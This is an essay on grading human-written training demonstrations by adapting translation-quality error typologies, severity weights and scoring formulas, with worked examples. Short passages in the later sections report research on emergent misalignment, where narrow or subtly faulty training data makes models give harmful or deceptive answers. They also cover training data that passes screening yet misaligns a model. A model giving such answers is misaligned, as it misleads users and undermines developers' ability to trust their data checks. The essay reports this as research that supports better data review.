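- Relevance: a passage does not help to answer the question.
- Completeness: the answer lacks detail or leaves out something it should include.
- References: an example, analogy or link is unhelpful.

Both the human and the GPT-4 answers scored well on factuality and relevance and poorly on completeness and references. For most error types, the score was the share of sentences without a marked error, regardless of severity. GPT-4 invented web links, while the human writers tended to digress. The experts preferred GPT-4's answer 81% of the time. That comparison is out of date, since the model dates from March 2023. It also isn't quite fair to paid writers, because the human answers were unpaid forum posts written without a specification.

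The experts showed low agreement on which answer was better. On a subset of about 15% of the questions, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.36, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. If the subset was spread evenly, the physics figure comes from only about 14 questions, so the ranking of fields means little. Even the highest figure is below the 0.67 that Krippendorff requires for tentative conclusions. These figures don't show whether the experts would have marked the same spans or chosen the same error types, which matters for a project that counts errors.

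The published examples suggest that completeness was too broad a type. Sachdeva and colleagues found recurring patterns in what experts marked as incomplete: unexplained concepts, unanswered parts of the question, unfinished or illogical passages, missing examples and unsupported claims. Only the unanswered parts are plainly omissions. An expert also marked as incomplete a claim that the artificial ingredients in diet drinks cause poor health, on the grounds that they do not necessarily do so, which is an objection to the claim's truth. The low completeness scores may therefore partly reflect experts using the category for many different kinds of problem.

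Completeness errors also varied in size. Experts could highlight a passage that needed more detail or mark the whole answer as incomplete. One answer about mortgages left out the disadvantages, and the researchers labeled all eight of its sentences "incomplete" when they converted the marks into training data. A scoring system that counts labeled sentences would record eight errors, though one added paragraph would fix the answer.

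When the experts explained their overall preferences, they often mentioned clarity, conciseness and ease of understanding. None of HaluQuestQA's five error types covers these, but MQM's style and audience dimensions would cover all three. The two typologies therefore complement each other fairly well, since HaluQuestQA covers content errors that MQM lacks.

### Automated relatives and recent adaptations

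Researchers have also trained models to mark errors. In *INSTRUCTSCORE*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 insert specified errors into correct sentences and explain them, then trained a smaller model on the results. The smaller model gives the location, type and severity of each error, with an explanation. The scoring uses Freitag and colleagues' weights for major and minor errors and their limit of five. Xu and colleagues tested the model on translations, image captions, descriptions of tables and short dialogues.

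InstructScore compares every text with a reference version, and a demonstration normally has none. The comparison also caused mistakes. In one report, the model flagged the phrase "whole family loves reading" as an error in a translation, though the phrase appeared only in the reference.

Sachdeva and colleagues avoided the need for references by training a model on their experts' marks to label each sentence complete or incomplete. In 37% of test cases, the model picked out exactly the sentences the experts had marked, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5. Much stronger models have replaced both, so these figures are a poor guide to what automated review could do in 2026.

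Most recent adaptations of MQM still assess translation. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) describes prompting models to mark errors, with the same limit and weights as InstructScore. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) is closer to language-model data because its texts are test questions for models. Its reviewers used a reduced typology with two top-level dimensions, accuracy and fluency/style. They also judged whether each translation was free of errors, and could answer "unsure". All of these texts had a source, so there was no need to divide the accuracy dimension.

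*Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) used models to mark errors in the same family of translated tests and found that most of the loss of quality came from accuracy errors, not style. If demonstrations follow the same pattern, reviewers will use the accuracy dimension most, even though it carries over worst to a written answer.

### A candidate typology

Experience in translation suggests that the ordinary MQM list would work badly for reviewing written answers. Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows*, studied what happened when reviewers at the translation company Unbabel applied a general typology, designed mainly around European languages, to Chinese, Japanese and Korean. An expert linguist checked their marks and found problems with the error type in 35.6% of them overall, and in 59.4% for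 Korean. Many of these problems arose because the list had no type for grammatical particles, so reviewers recorded particle errors in Japanese and Korean as preposition errors. Reviewers of written answers would have to improvise in the same way if their list had no type for false statements.

The typology below is built from MQM, DONKII and HaluQuestQA, and no project has tested it. It has only eight types, but a project can subdivide any type that turns out to be common. It needs its own name because W3C's terms do not allow an altered version of the MQM list to be called MQM.

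| Type | Definition | Example | Rule for the commonest confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | A statement or calculation is wrong, or a cited source does not exist | An answer about nuclear weapons calls uranium a fairly rare element | If the supplied material settles the point, mark "unfaithful" |
| Unfaithful | The answer breaks an instruction in the prompt, or contradicts or strays beyond material it should keep to | The prompt asks for a two-letter abbreviation and gets three letters | If the requested content is missing altogether, mark "incomplete" |
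| Incomplete | The answer lacks something that the prompt or guidelines require, or that any reader would need in order to use it | The prompt asks for the pros and cons of a mortgage and gets only the pros | Name the missing item and the reason it is necessary. If a sentence is false as it stands, mark "factual error" |
| Irrelevant | The answer would lose nothing if the passage were gone | An explanation of migraines mentions that the writer's wife has them | If the content is useful but wordy, mark "style and terminology" |
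| Unsuitable for the reader | The answer assumes the wrong knowledge, country or circumstances | A beginner's guide to screen resolution never makes clear what supersampling is | If an expert would miss the content too, mark "incomplete" |
| Style and terminology | The answer breaks a written rule on tone, length or wording, or a convention of the field | "Deduct" appears for "debit" in a financial text | If the wrong term makes a statement false, mark "factual error". If there is no rule or convention, mark nothing |
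| Language and formatting | There is a fault in grammar, spelling, punctuation, local formats, layout or links | A table loses its columns | If the slip changes the meaning, as a missing "not" does, mark the type that fits the new meaning |
| Prompt fault | The prompt lacks information, rests on a false assumption or asks for something outside the project's scope | The prompt asks for a summary of an article that is not attached | Mark the answer as well only if the writer covered up the problem |

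Some faults from the earlier lists still need to be classified. HaluQuestQA's references type is not needed, because an invented link is a factual error and a confusing analogy is unsuitable for the reader. An answer that contradicts itself on a matter of fact contains a factual error, since at least one of the statements must be wrong. A missing item counts as one error however many sentences surround the gap, and the reviewer can record it at the end of the answer, much as ESA reviewers do. Dangerous but accurate content needs a separate safety review, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues also concluded.

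An invented example contains four types of error. The prompt is "Explain to my ten-year-old why we have leap years, and tell her when the next one is." The answer correctly states that the Earth takes about 365 and a quarter days to go round the Sun, but then makes a factual error by stating that the calendar adds a day every three years. It defines a year as the interval between vernal equinoxes, which is unsuitable for a ten-year-old. It mentions that Julius Caesar was murdered in 44 BC, which is irrelevant, although his reform of the calendar would have been relevant. The answer is also incomplete because it doesn't give the date of the next leap year. Of these four errors, only the unsuitable definition obviously fits one of MQM's current dimensions.

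Reviewers would find cases that these rules do not settle. Silva and colleagues addressed this by interviewing reviewers about what they found hard, running a pilot, and revising their guidelines to include decision trees and a section on tricky cases. They also required reviewers to choose the most specific type available. A demonstration project could use their check to test the typology itself, by having an experienced reviewer count how many of several hundred marks have the wrong type. If most of the mistakes involved the same two types, the project should probably merge them.

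### Faults that are not the writer's

Translation reviewers can already record a problem without blaming the translator. LILT, a translation platform, lists "Source" as an eighth error category beside MQM's seven dimensions, and MQM's neutral severity level carries no penalty points. Graders can treat a fault in the prompt the same way, giving the writer no penalty points and sending a note to whoever supplied the prompt.

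Such faults could be common where prompts come from the public. In HaluQuestQA, the experts found misconceptions in about 40% of the questions on technology and economics. Some of their objections were strict. One expert faulted a question about how GPS can be free, noting that American taxpayers fund it, which is arguably the answer to the question. A project should therefore reserve this error type for assumptions that would make a literal answer misleading.

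A faulty prompt can still lead to a valuable demonstration. One Alpaca item asks for a tweet about an article on an animal rescue in Thailand but doesn't include the article, and the model wrote that 63 bears are free. Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that a model should ask for the missing material instead of inventing it. A human writer who replied by requesting the article would have written a good example of that behaviour. The reviewer would mark a fault in the prompt but no error in the answer, and the project might want to keep the item. Similarly, under HaluQuestQA's guidelines, experts noted whether either answer corrected the false assumption they had marked in a question.

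Text that a writer has secretly taken from a model may contain no errors to mark, even though the buyer paid for human writing and did not receive it. W3C faced a similar problem with translation memories, which are stores of past translations that software reuses. An inappropriate match from the store used to be an error type, but a later outline moves it to "root cause". The same solution would suit demonstrations. The reviewer would mark any errors by type as usual and record suspected model text in a separate field, as a possible cause of those errors and a possible breach of the writer's contract.

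It is hard to prove that a chatbot wrote an answer, and a detector's result alone is weak grounds for refusing to pay someone. Sachdeva and colleagues ran their Reddit answers through GPTZero, a commercial detector, which flagged none of them, but they acknowledge that such tools have limits. They also forbade their experts to use chatbots and checked the written reasons by hand.

Leftover phrases are better evidence, but they need careful reading. The marking instructions in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) count additional text such as "Here is the translation" as a major error. In a demonstration, "Here is the e-mail" may be a good opening, because the writer is supplying an assistant's words. A sentence addressed to the writer instead of the person who sent the prompt, such as "I've made it sound more human, as you asked", would be much harder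 to explain.

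## What does a flawed demonstration do to the model trained on it?

An error in a translation harms its readers, but hardly anyone reads a demonstration after it has been reviewed. An error in a demonstration harms users only if the model learns from it. Translation's severity levels may therefore be a poor guide for grading demonstrations, because the errors that are worst for a reader may not be the worst to train on.

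A translation reviewer would probably mark the wrong date for a battle as a major error, but one such error among tens of thousands of training items may have no noticeable effect on the model. A writer who presents a rough guess as a known figure may happen to be right, and then no reader would object. But if many writers do this, the model may learn to present its own guesses as known facts.

### Slips and habits

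The PLLuM models followed Polish e-mail conventions after training on fewer than 100 good examples. In a Polish e-mail, the line after the greeting starts with a lower-case letter if the greeting ends in a comma, and there is no comma between the closing phrase and the signature. English e-mails differ on both points. The e-mails in PLLuM's pre-training text were inconsistent, and early versions of the models alternated between the Polish and English conventions.

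Pęzik and colleagues report that a model learned correct comma use from 100 consistent e-mails. They give no compliance rates or comparison model, so it is unclear whether 30 e-mails would have been enough. But 100 e-mails with the same comma mistake could presumably teach a model that mistake, even though a translation reviewer would treat each instance as trivial.

In a small experiment they call preliminary, Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained two copies of a three-billion-parameter model on 6,985 items from 117 tasks. About 8% of the first copy's training items were faulty, and the second copy's training data had corrected items from the same tasks in their place. On new tasks, the models scored 35.7 and 35.9 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording of an answer follows a reference answer. The model trained on the faulty items even answered some items correctly when its training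 data had the wrong answer for them.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested T0, an older model that other researchers had trained on the Public Pool of Prompts. One prompt template in that collection asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and by mistake every training answer for it was blank. When given this template, T0 always returned a blank answer. It had seen no correct answers for the template in training, whereas the faulty items in the first experiment were mixed with many sound ones. The first experiment also measured average performance on other tasks, so it could easily have missed errors confined to the faulty tasks.

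Older research on machine translation found that some types of error in training data harm a model much more than others. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (2018) added bad sentence pairs to a clean German–English training set. The most harmful pairs had a copy of the German sentence as their "translation." Adding as many of these as there were clean pairs cut the BLEU score, which measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation, from 27.2 to 3.2. With a fifth as many copied pairs, the system still left 60% of the test sentences in German.

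Pairs of unrelated sentences lowered scores by at most 1.9 points, and three other types of error lowered them by at most 0.7. Copying probably does more harm because it is a simple rule that a model can learn, whereas mismatched sentences follow no rule. These translation systems were trained from scratch, so the figures do not apply to SFT.

The evidence on confident guessing is thinner. If a writer looks up an obscure fact that the model never learned in its earlier training, even a correct demonstration may teach the model to produce specific details without any basis for them. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) provides the closest evidence. Researchers trained Llama 3 models on sets of different sizes, with items sorted by how well the model already knew the facts. Performance peaked at 240 items. With 1,920 items, performance depended heavily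 on how well the model had known the material beforehand.

The researchers measured knowledge, so the connection to guessing is an inference. If it holds, a true and well-written answer could be a bad demonstration for one model and a good one for another. A reviewer who sees only the text could not mark the mismatch as an error.

### Training on wrong answers

Mathematical reasoning seems surprisingly tolerant of errors. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems. Software checked the final answers and marked 22,222 solutions correct and 25,778 incorrect. The researchers then trained some models only on the correct solutions and others only on the incorrect ones.

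The models trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the maths accuracy of those trained on correct solutions, and 94.7% of their improvement over the base model. They even got better at the problems whose wrong solutions they had trained on. One model's accuracy on these problems rose from about 13% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on correct solutions.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) points out that a solution with the wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) supports this with experiments that altered correct solutions before training. Changing digits, keywords or the final answer did little damage to the trained model, but inserting, deleting or shuffling whole steps did much more. A reviewer who counts errors would tend to rank these faults the other way round, treating a wrong result as a major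 error and a strange order of steps as a matter of style.

These results may not apply to most demonstrations. In maths, the model learns a procedure it can use on other problems, whereas an answer about a drug dose or a tenant's rights is useful mainly for the fact it contains. The two training sets also contained different mixes of problems. Harder problems produce more wrong solutions, and practice on harder problems may have made up for some of the errors.

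Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, studied material closer to ordinary advice. Three experts sorted examples on finance, health, law and coding into correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong, and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86, on a scale similar to alpha's). The researchers then trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, with 10% to 90% of each set correct. They repeated each of the 35 combinations three times and had a model judge the answers to 100 new questions in each field.

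In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply as the share of correct examples went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. The researchers also tested for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow, faulty data makes a model give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. In these three fields, misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the examples were wrong. When most of the data was wrong, models trained on subtle errors performed better in their field than those trained on obvious errors, but in finance and law their answers were less morally aligned. This is a problem for graders because reviewers are most likely to miss subtle errors.

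A tolerable error rate is hard to derive from this study. Ouyang and colleagues write in their abstract that 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance in the field, but describe the effects as insignificant in their results. Their "100% correct" point is the original GPT-4o with no further training, so any gap between 90% and 100% mixes the effect of the errors with the effect of SFT itself, which can lower performance even when the data is good.

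### Do quality scores predict a better model?

The case for training on a few clean examples dates largely from 2023. LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", was a small, carefully chosen dataset drawn partly from forums and wikis. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) describes AlpaGasus as selecting training examples using quality scores from a language model. Both encouraged the idea that developers should judge examples strictly and discard most of them.

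Later comparisons are less favourable to very small sets. *OpenDataArena* (2025) trained three models on more than 120 datasets and tested them on 22 benchmarks. LIMA and LIMO, a similarly small dataset for maths, produced large gains per example, but models trained on them often did worse than those trained on larger curated sets. LIMO even lowered the maths score of Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the three models.

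The same comparison gives some support to grading, because datasets whose answers scored higher for correctness and completeness tended to produce better models. However, the strongest correlation was with answer length. Any quality score that favours long answers would therefore look like a good predictor in maths, where that correlation was 0.81, and a bad one in code, where it was −0.29.

A dataset that is good for one model may be poor for its successor. The ranking of maths datasets was almost the same whether the researchers used Qwen2.5 or the newer Qwen3, with a correlation of 0.90. For general instruction datasets, which are closest to ordinary demonstrations, the correlation was −0.32. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 had already learned most of what it could from the general datasets. The comparison covered only the best datasets in each field, which probably made the general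 rankings less stable.

In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether quality scores for datasets predict the performance of models trained on them. They calculated 18 measures for 8 to 14 datasets in each of six fields and trained three models on the datasets. None of the existing measures was reliable across all six fields. One that rates the expertise a text requires did well in maths and science but badly on general text. Another was the best predictor in finance but almost useless in maths and science. Some correlated positively with performance in some fields or models and negatively in others, so following them would sometimes have meant choosing the worse data.

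The researchers' own measure compares a whole dataset with a reference set from the target field. It was the only measure with an average correlation above 0.70 in maths, science and medicine, but it was weak in finance and law. Correlations based on so few datasets are imprecise. More importantly for grading, software produced all 18 measures, and none counted errors marked by trained reviewers. The measures' failures are a reason to check whether error counts predict how trained models perform, but they don't show that error counts would fail too.

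Liang and colleagues also asked a range of AI systems to write training data from textbooks, and told some of them to make it faithful, varied and self-contained. They added each result to Dolly-15k, a general instruction dataset from the software company Databricks. With Llama 3.1 8B, all 12 maths additions, including those written to these instructions, lowered the average maths score, which was 11.7 with Dolly-15k alone. All 12 finance additions raised the finance score.

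*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared five ways of selecting examples by difficulty and found that random selection was consistently competitive and often did best. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models and found that perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, consistently predicted how well supervised fine-tuning worked. Reviewers can't tell a text's perplexity by reading it, and perplexity depends on the model as well as the text.

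### How to isolate the effect of quality

Most filtering experiments can't isolate the effect of quality, because removing bad examples also changes other things about the training set. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared a model trained on 1,000 reasoning traces (written-out solutions) with one trained on only the 421 that had correct answers. The model trained on the filtered set did worse on the AIME25 maths competition, scoring 43.3% instead of 50.0%. But the filtered set was less than half the size, and the filter had mainly removed long solutions to hard problems. AIME25 also has only 30 problems, so the gap amounts to two of them.

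Adding bad data also changes the size of the training set. Yu and colleagues started with 512 correct solutions and added five times as many incorrect ones, which raised average maths accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%. Because the larger set had six times as much material, the result shows only that adding incorrect solutions helped when correct ones were scarce, not that an incorrect solution is as good as a correct one.

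A better experiment would keep the prompts the same and change only the errors. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) provides a template. The researchers trained two copies of a model on the same 8,978 target answers, one with clean prompts and the other with errors inserted into the prompts. Because both copies went through SFT, any difference between them had to come from the errors. For grading, the errors would need to be in the answers. A project could start with three training sets:

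| Training set | Answers | What a comparison with the clean set would test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Reviewers have found no errors | |
| Scattered errors | One answer in ten contains a factual error, each on a different subject | Whether unrelated slips wash out |
| Repeated habit | One answer in ten presents a guess as a fact | Whether the model guesses more on new questions |

Each flawed answer should be about as long as its clean version. The project should train several models on each set to measure random variation, and repeat the experiment with different proportions of flawed answers. It should test for the specific fault as well as overall performance, because an average score could hide a problem like T0's blank answers.

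Some error types are harder to isolate. Removing a necessary step makes an answer shorter, and filling the gap may introduce an irrelevant passage. Inserted errors may also differ from the ones people make. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that their automatic detection methods beat chance by more than 34 percentage points on artificial errors, but by only 10 to 13 on natural ones. A demonstration project could avoid this problem by saving each writer's first draft alongside the corrected version. Normal review would then produce matched pairs with real errors, although the project would have to discard pairs in which the writer also changed other things.

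### Faults that belong to the whole set

If 300 demonstrations all end with an offer of further help, the model may learn to end every answer that way, even though a reviewer can read each demonstration and find nothing wrong with it. Similarly, if no writer admits to not knowing something, the set lacks an example of that behaviour, though every answer may be correct.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues told their annotators to treat two items as equally good if one was better only because it added variety to the dataset. This is a reasonable rule for labelling errors, but someone else then has to check the whole set for variety.

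An example's value can also depend on the other examples in the training set. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) scored examples by how much each one helped when added to a random pool, then compared a training set of only top-scoring examples with one that was half top scorers and half random. In instruction tuning, the mixed set did better in three of five setups. According to the paper, scores based on a random pool are a less accurate guide once the set is no longer random.

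Variety isn't always important, however. When Yu and colleagues kept the amount of training data roughly constant, training on many solutions to each of 500 maths problems worked about as well as training on a few solutions to each of 16,000. The solutions may have supplied enough variety, or variety may matter less when the model is learning one way of reasoning.

Harmless items can also have harmful effects in combination. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, describes models trained on two sets of harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. A model judge rated 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers as misaligned, similar to the rates others had reported after training on deliberately bad data. The judge may have mistaken odd answers for misaligned ones, but reviewers looking for false or dangerous statements would have found little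 to mark in either dataset. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass screening and still misalign a model.

Reviewers can catch some of these faults by considering what would happen if there were many similar examples. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) prompts a model to judge each training example this way. Human reviewers who did the same would take a confident guess more seriously than an isolated typing error, but they would still need to know which features recur.

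To find patterns that repeat across demonstrations, someone has to look at them together, for example by counting common openings, answer lengths and admissions of uncertainty. Sorting the results by writer would help, because PLLuM's writers contributed several hundred items each on average. One writer's favourite phrase could therefore appear in more demonstrations than there were e-mails that changed the models' punctuation.

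## How heavily should each error count?

Under MQM's default multipliers, one major error counts as much as five minor ones, and one critical error as much as 25. These multipliers can determine whether a text passes, but apparently no one has derived them from the harm errors do. Lommel and colleagues recommend exponential steps because risk and impact rise quickly from one severity level to the next, and they let each user choose the values.

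### Where the weights come from

Users have chosen different weights for major and critical errors. At the company Translated, a major error counts only twice as much as a minor one, according to *A Bayesian approach to translators' reliability assessment* (2022), which analyses more than 74,000 jobs scored this way. The MQM standard once recommended 10 for a major error. Freitag and colleagues chose 5 to keep their ranking of translation systems stable. That is a sensible aim for comparing systems but has nothing to do with readers. The multiplier for critical errors is 25 in *LQM* (2026), which evaluates translation between English and Arabic dialects, and 10 in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024).

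The best evidence for counting a major error about five times as heavily as a minor one comes from Error Span Annotation (ESA). Kocmi and colleagues had reviewers mark errors and give overall scores, then looked for the error weights that made the marked errors track those scores most closely. With a minor error fixed at 1, the best weight for a major error was 4.8. This result may partly reflect the tutorial the reviewers had completed beforehand, which told them to take off 20 points for one minor error and 80 for one major error, a ratio of four to one.

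Asking ordinary readers how they feel about a translation is a poor way to decide how heavily each error should count. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) measured people's willingness to reuse a translation tool after they saw one of three kinds of error. A harmless fluency error put them off about as much as an error of meaning with real consequences (the difference was not significant). A harmless error of meaning did not put them off in the same way. Readers who don't know the source language can still notice a clumsy sentence, but they may miss a change in meaning.

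Measuring the consequences of errors directly would be better. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* measures how errors in translated test questions affect language models' accuracy. One Slovenian translation changed feet to metres, which made the calculation impossible. Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points, after the researchers adjusted for faults in the English originals. Researchers could do a similar analysis to compare the harm from major and minor errors, and use the results to set their weights. For demonstrations, they could give people answers with known errors and measure how often those people then make a wrong decision.

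Some projects use professional opinion to set limits on the total penalty rather than the weight of each error. Prieto Ramos (2023), in *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics*, links penalty points per 1,000 words to quality levels that match what professional translators in international institutions expect. A demonstration project could do this fairly easily with its own senior reviewers, though the limits would reflect what those reviewers tolerate rather than how much harm the errors do.

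### How much the choice of weights matters

The weight given to each error often has little effect on how translation systems rank. Freitag and colleagues ranked ten sets of translations in each of two language pairs. When they counted only major errors, two adjacent sets swapped places in each language pair, and the rest of the order stayed the same. When they counted only minor errors, the ranking of translations into German stayed similar, but the ranking of translations from Chinese into English changed a lot. In that ranking, a set by human translators fell from second place to last.

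This is because minor-error penalties in the Chinese–English data ranged only from 0.74 to 0.82 points per segment, while major-error penalties ranged from 2.71 to 5.08. Even with a weight of 1 instead of 5, major errors would have separated the systems more than minor errors did.

Weights matter more when competitors make different kinds of mistakes. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, compared five commercial speech-translation systems with 26 human interpreters working from English into Chinese. On one of the four texts, part of a prepared political speech, the strength of one system depended heavily on the weights:

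| Weight of a major error, with minor errors at 1 | Human interpreters the system beat, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 22 |
| 5 | 21 |
| 10 | 18 |
| Only major errors count | 15 |

On the other three texts the result hardly changed. Writers of demonstrations could differ in the same way. A writer who makes typos but checks every fact would do well under a scheme that weights major errors heavily, and a polished writer who occasionally gets a fact badly wrong would do better under Translated's scheme.

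Stable rankings are also less reassuring for demonstrations than for translation systems. A system's score averages hundreds or thousands of segments, so an occasional odd result has little effect. When a writer's single answer fails by two points, there are no other results to average it with.

### Do five minor errors equal a major one?

The scoring formula assumes that five minor errors count as much as one major error. A direct test would have the same people judge texts with five minor errors and matched texts with one major error. No one seems to have published such a test.

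Indirect evidence suggests that adding up errors loses some information about quality. Kocmi and colleagues took reviewers' overall scores and totals calculated from the errors the same reviewers had marked, and compared both with independent expert scores. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.227 with the expert scores, and the error totals had a rank correlation of 0.170. The gap was smaller for a second group of reviewers, at 0.250 against 0.236. All of these correlations are low, and the gap could come from weaknesses that the reviewers noticed but did not mark, rather than from adding up the errors.

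Adding up errors can give a misleading score. Five spelling mistakes in a recipe will not spoil the cake, but one wrong oven temperature will, and once the temperature is wrong, the spelling hardly matters. Several slips that would be harmless alone can also make an instruction impossible to follow when they occur in the same sentence. A reviewer should then mark the sentence as one major error instead of adding up the slips.

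Adding up errors makes more sense when they are of the same kind. Ten spelling mistakes are probably about twice as annoying as five, and a project can use the total to decide whether an answer needs proofreading. But a single limit on the total for all kinds of error can let an answer with a factual error pass because its spelling is good, and it is much less clear that such an answer should pass.

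### Severity levels for demonstrations

A demonstration needs two judgements of severity, one about a user who relied on this answer and one about a model that learned to answer in the same way. The definitions below are a proposal:

| Severity level | Harm to a user who relied on the answer | Harm from a model that learned to answer this way |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The user can easily see past the fault and still gets what they asked for | The fault is specific to this answer, or would be only a blemish if the model repeated it |
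| Major | The user comes away with an important false belief, or can't do what they asked about | The model would often mislead people or break one of the project's main rules |
| Critical | The user could suffer serious physical, financial or legal harm | The model could cause that kind of harm across many different questions |

The neutral level can stay as it is, for matters of taste and faults in the prompt.

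A reviewer can use the prompt and the answer to judge how much an error would harm a user. The harm from training on the error depends on what recurs across the whole set, so the project manager should judge that instead. The manager should keep a list of habits the model must not learn, each with a severity level, and add any new ones found when checking the full set.

There is too little evidence on training harm to support separate multipliers, so a project might as well start with 1, 5 and 25 for both columns. It should not add the two columns together, because no one knows how much misleading one user matters compared with making the model slightly worse. The simplest rule is to record both levels and use the higher one to decide whether the answer needs correcting.

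### One demonstration, graded from start to finish

Suppose the prompt is "One of my radiators is hot at the bottom but cold at the top. How do I fix it?" The project's guidelines ask for plain instructions that a householder can follow. A writer submits this invented answer of 180 words:

A radiator that is hot at the bottom but cold at the top usually has air trapped inside, which you can let out in a few minutes by bleeding it. You first turn off the heating and let the radiator cool so that hot water doesn't spray out. Holding a cloth and a bowl under the small square valve near the top at one end, you then use a radiator key to turn it slowly anticlockwise, about half a turn, until you hear air hissing out. When the hissing stops and water starts to drip, you turn the key back to close the valve, without overtightening it. Letting out air lowers the boiler pressure, so if the gauge reads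 below 1 bar, you need to top up the system by following the boiler's manual. You can then turn the heating back on and check that the radiator warms up.

The reviewer first checks whether the steps are true and finds that the key has to turn anticlockwise. The answer covers the whole job, including the boiler pressure that people often forget, so nothing is missing. A second reading for relevance and language turns up two more errors:

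| Error | Type | Harm to the user | Harm through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clockwise" | Factual error | Major: the key tightens the valve and no air comes out | Minor: it is one wrong fact about one tool |
| The sentence about the writer's flat | Irrelevant | Minor: the user reads one unnecessary sentence | Major: the model could learn to invent a home and personal experience |
| "it's original position" | Language and formatting | Minor | Minor |

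Both columns total 7 points, but a different error is serious in each. A reviewer who thought only of the user would ask the writer to correct "clockwise" and might leave in the mention of the flat. For the model, mentioning the flat is probably the worse error, especially if other writers have also included details from their own lives.

The score should weight each error by its harm to the user. An answer with seven penalty points in 180 words has 38.9 points per 1,000 words. If the project accepts 20 points per 1,000 words and has a pass mark of 85, the scaling factor is 0.75 and the calibrated score is 70.8, so the answer fails.

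Suppose the writer then adds 420 words about the history of central heating and the merits of different boilers, without making any new factual or grammatical errors. The same 7 points now come to 11.7 per 1,000 words, so the score rises to 91.3 and the answer passes, although the user still can't open the valve.

A reviewer could mark the padding as irrelevant, but that barely helps. If it counts as a minor error, the total rises to 8 points and the score is 90.0. A major error would bring the total to 12 points and the score to exactly 85, which still passes under Lommel and colleagues' rule. Using the higher severity from the two columns doesn't solve the problem either, because the total before any mark for padding is then 11 points, which gives a score of 54.2 at 180 words but 86.3 at 600.

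The weight given to a major error changes how much the writer must pad the answer for it to pass. If the project still accepted 20 points per 1,000 words, the answer would pass at 200 words with Translated's weight of 2, at 350 with MQM's weight of 5, and at 600 with the older weight of 10.

### Long samples, short samples and the non-linear model

Translation buyers ran into a version of this problem years ago. One very large buyer, quoted by Lommel and colleagues, asked its reviewers to report any score that differed from their own impression. The scores were "overly harsh" on very short samples and "too lenient" on very long ones. The buyer would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation. A proportional rule suggests a threshold of seven for seven pages, but the buyer would prefer to fail that sample at three or four.

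Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, propose letting the number of accepted points grow more slowly than the text:

accepted points = a × ln(1 + b × number of words)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, b controls how sharply the curve bends, and a sets the overall strictness. A project finds both numbers by choosing limits for two lengths. The longer text must have the higher limit, but by a smaller factor than its extra length. In Gladkoff and colleagues' example, the limits are 2 points for 250 words and 5 points for 1,000, which makes b about 0.00288 and a about 3.69. The calibrated score is then:

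score = 100 − (100 − pass mark) × penalty points ÷ accepted points

To compare this with the radiator example, one can keep the same bend and raise a to 14.75, so that the limit at 1,000 words is again 20 points:

| Words | Points accepted by the proportional rule | Points accepted by the non-linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 250 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 600 | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
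| 2,000 | 40.0 | 28.2 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 40.3 |

With this curve, the proportional rule stays within 20% of the non-linear one only between 579 and 1,460 words. The radiator answer is far outside that range.

The evidence for a curve is reasonable for long texts. Gladkoff and colleagues asked quality managers at three large institutions how many errors they would accept in samples of different lengths. They showed the lengths in random order, hid earlier answers and told the managers not to calculate. At all three institutions, tolerance grew more slowly than the text. Gladkoff and colleagues also describe a 5,000-word marketing translation with 23 minor errors that passed under a proportional rule, although expert reviewers had rejected it. Under the non-linear model, the limit was 16. *Beyond linearity* (Pantcheva, 2023) reports a similar pattern at the translation company RWS, where research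 found that reviewers became more sensitive to errors as samples got longer.

The evidence is much weaker for short texts. One institution's published answers begin at two pages, or about 500 words. It would accept two minor errors in two pages, three in three, four in four and five in five, which is proportional. Beyond five pages, the accepted number rises more slowly, to six errors in seven pages, seven in ten and eight in twenty. Most demonstrations are shorter than five pages, so these answers give little reason to abandon the proportional rule for them. The managers also answered from experience and did not judge real texts.

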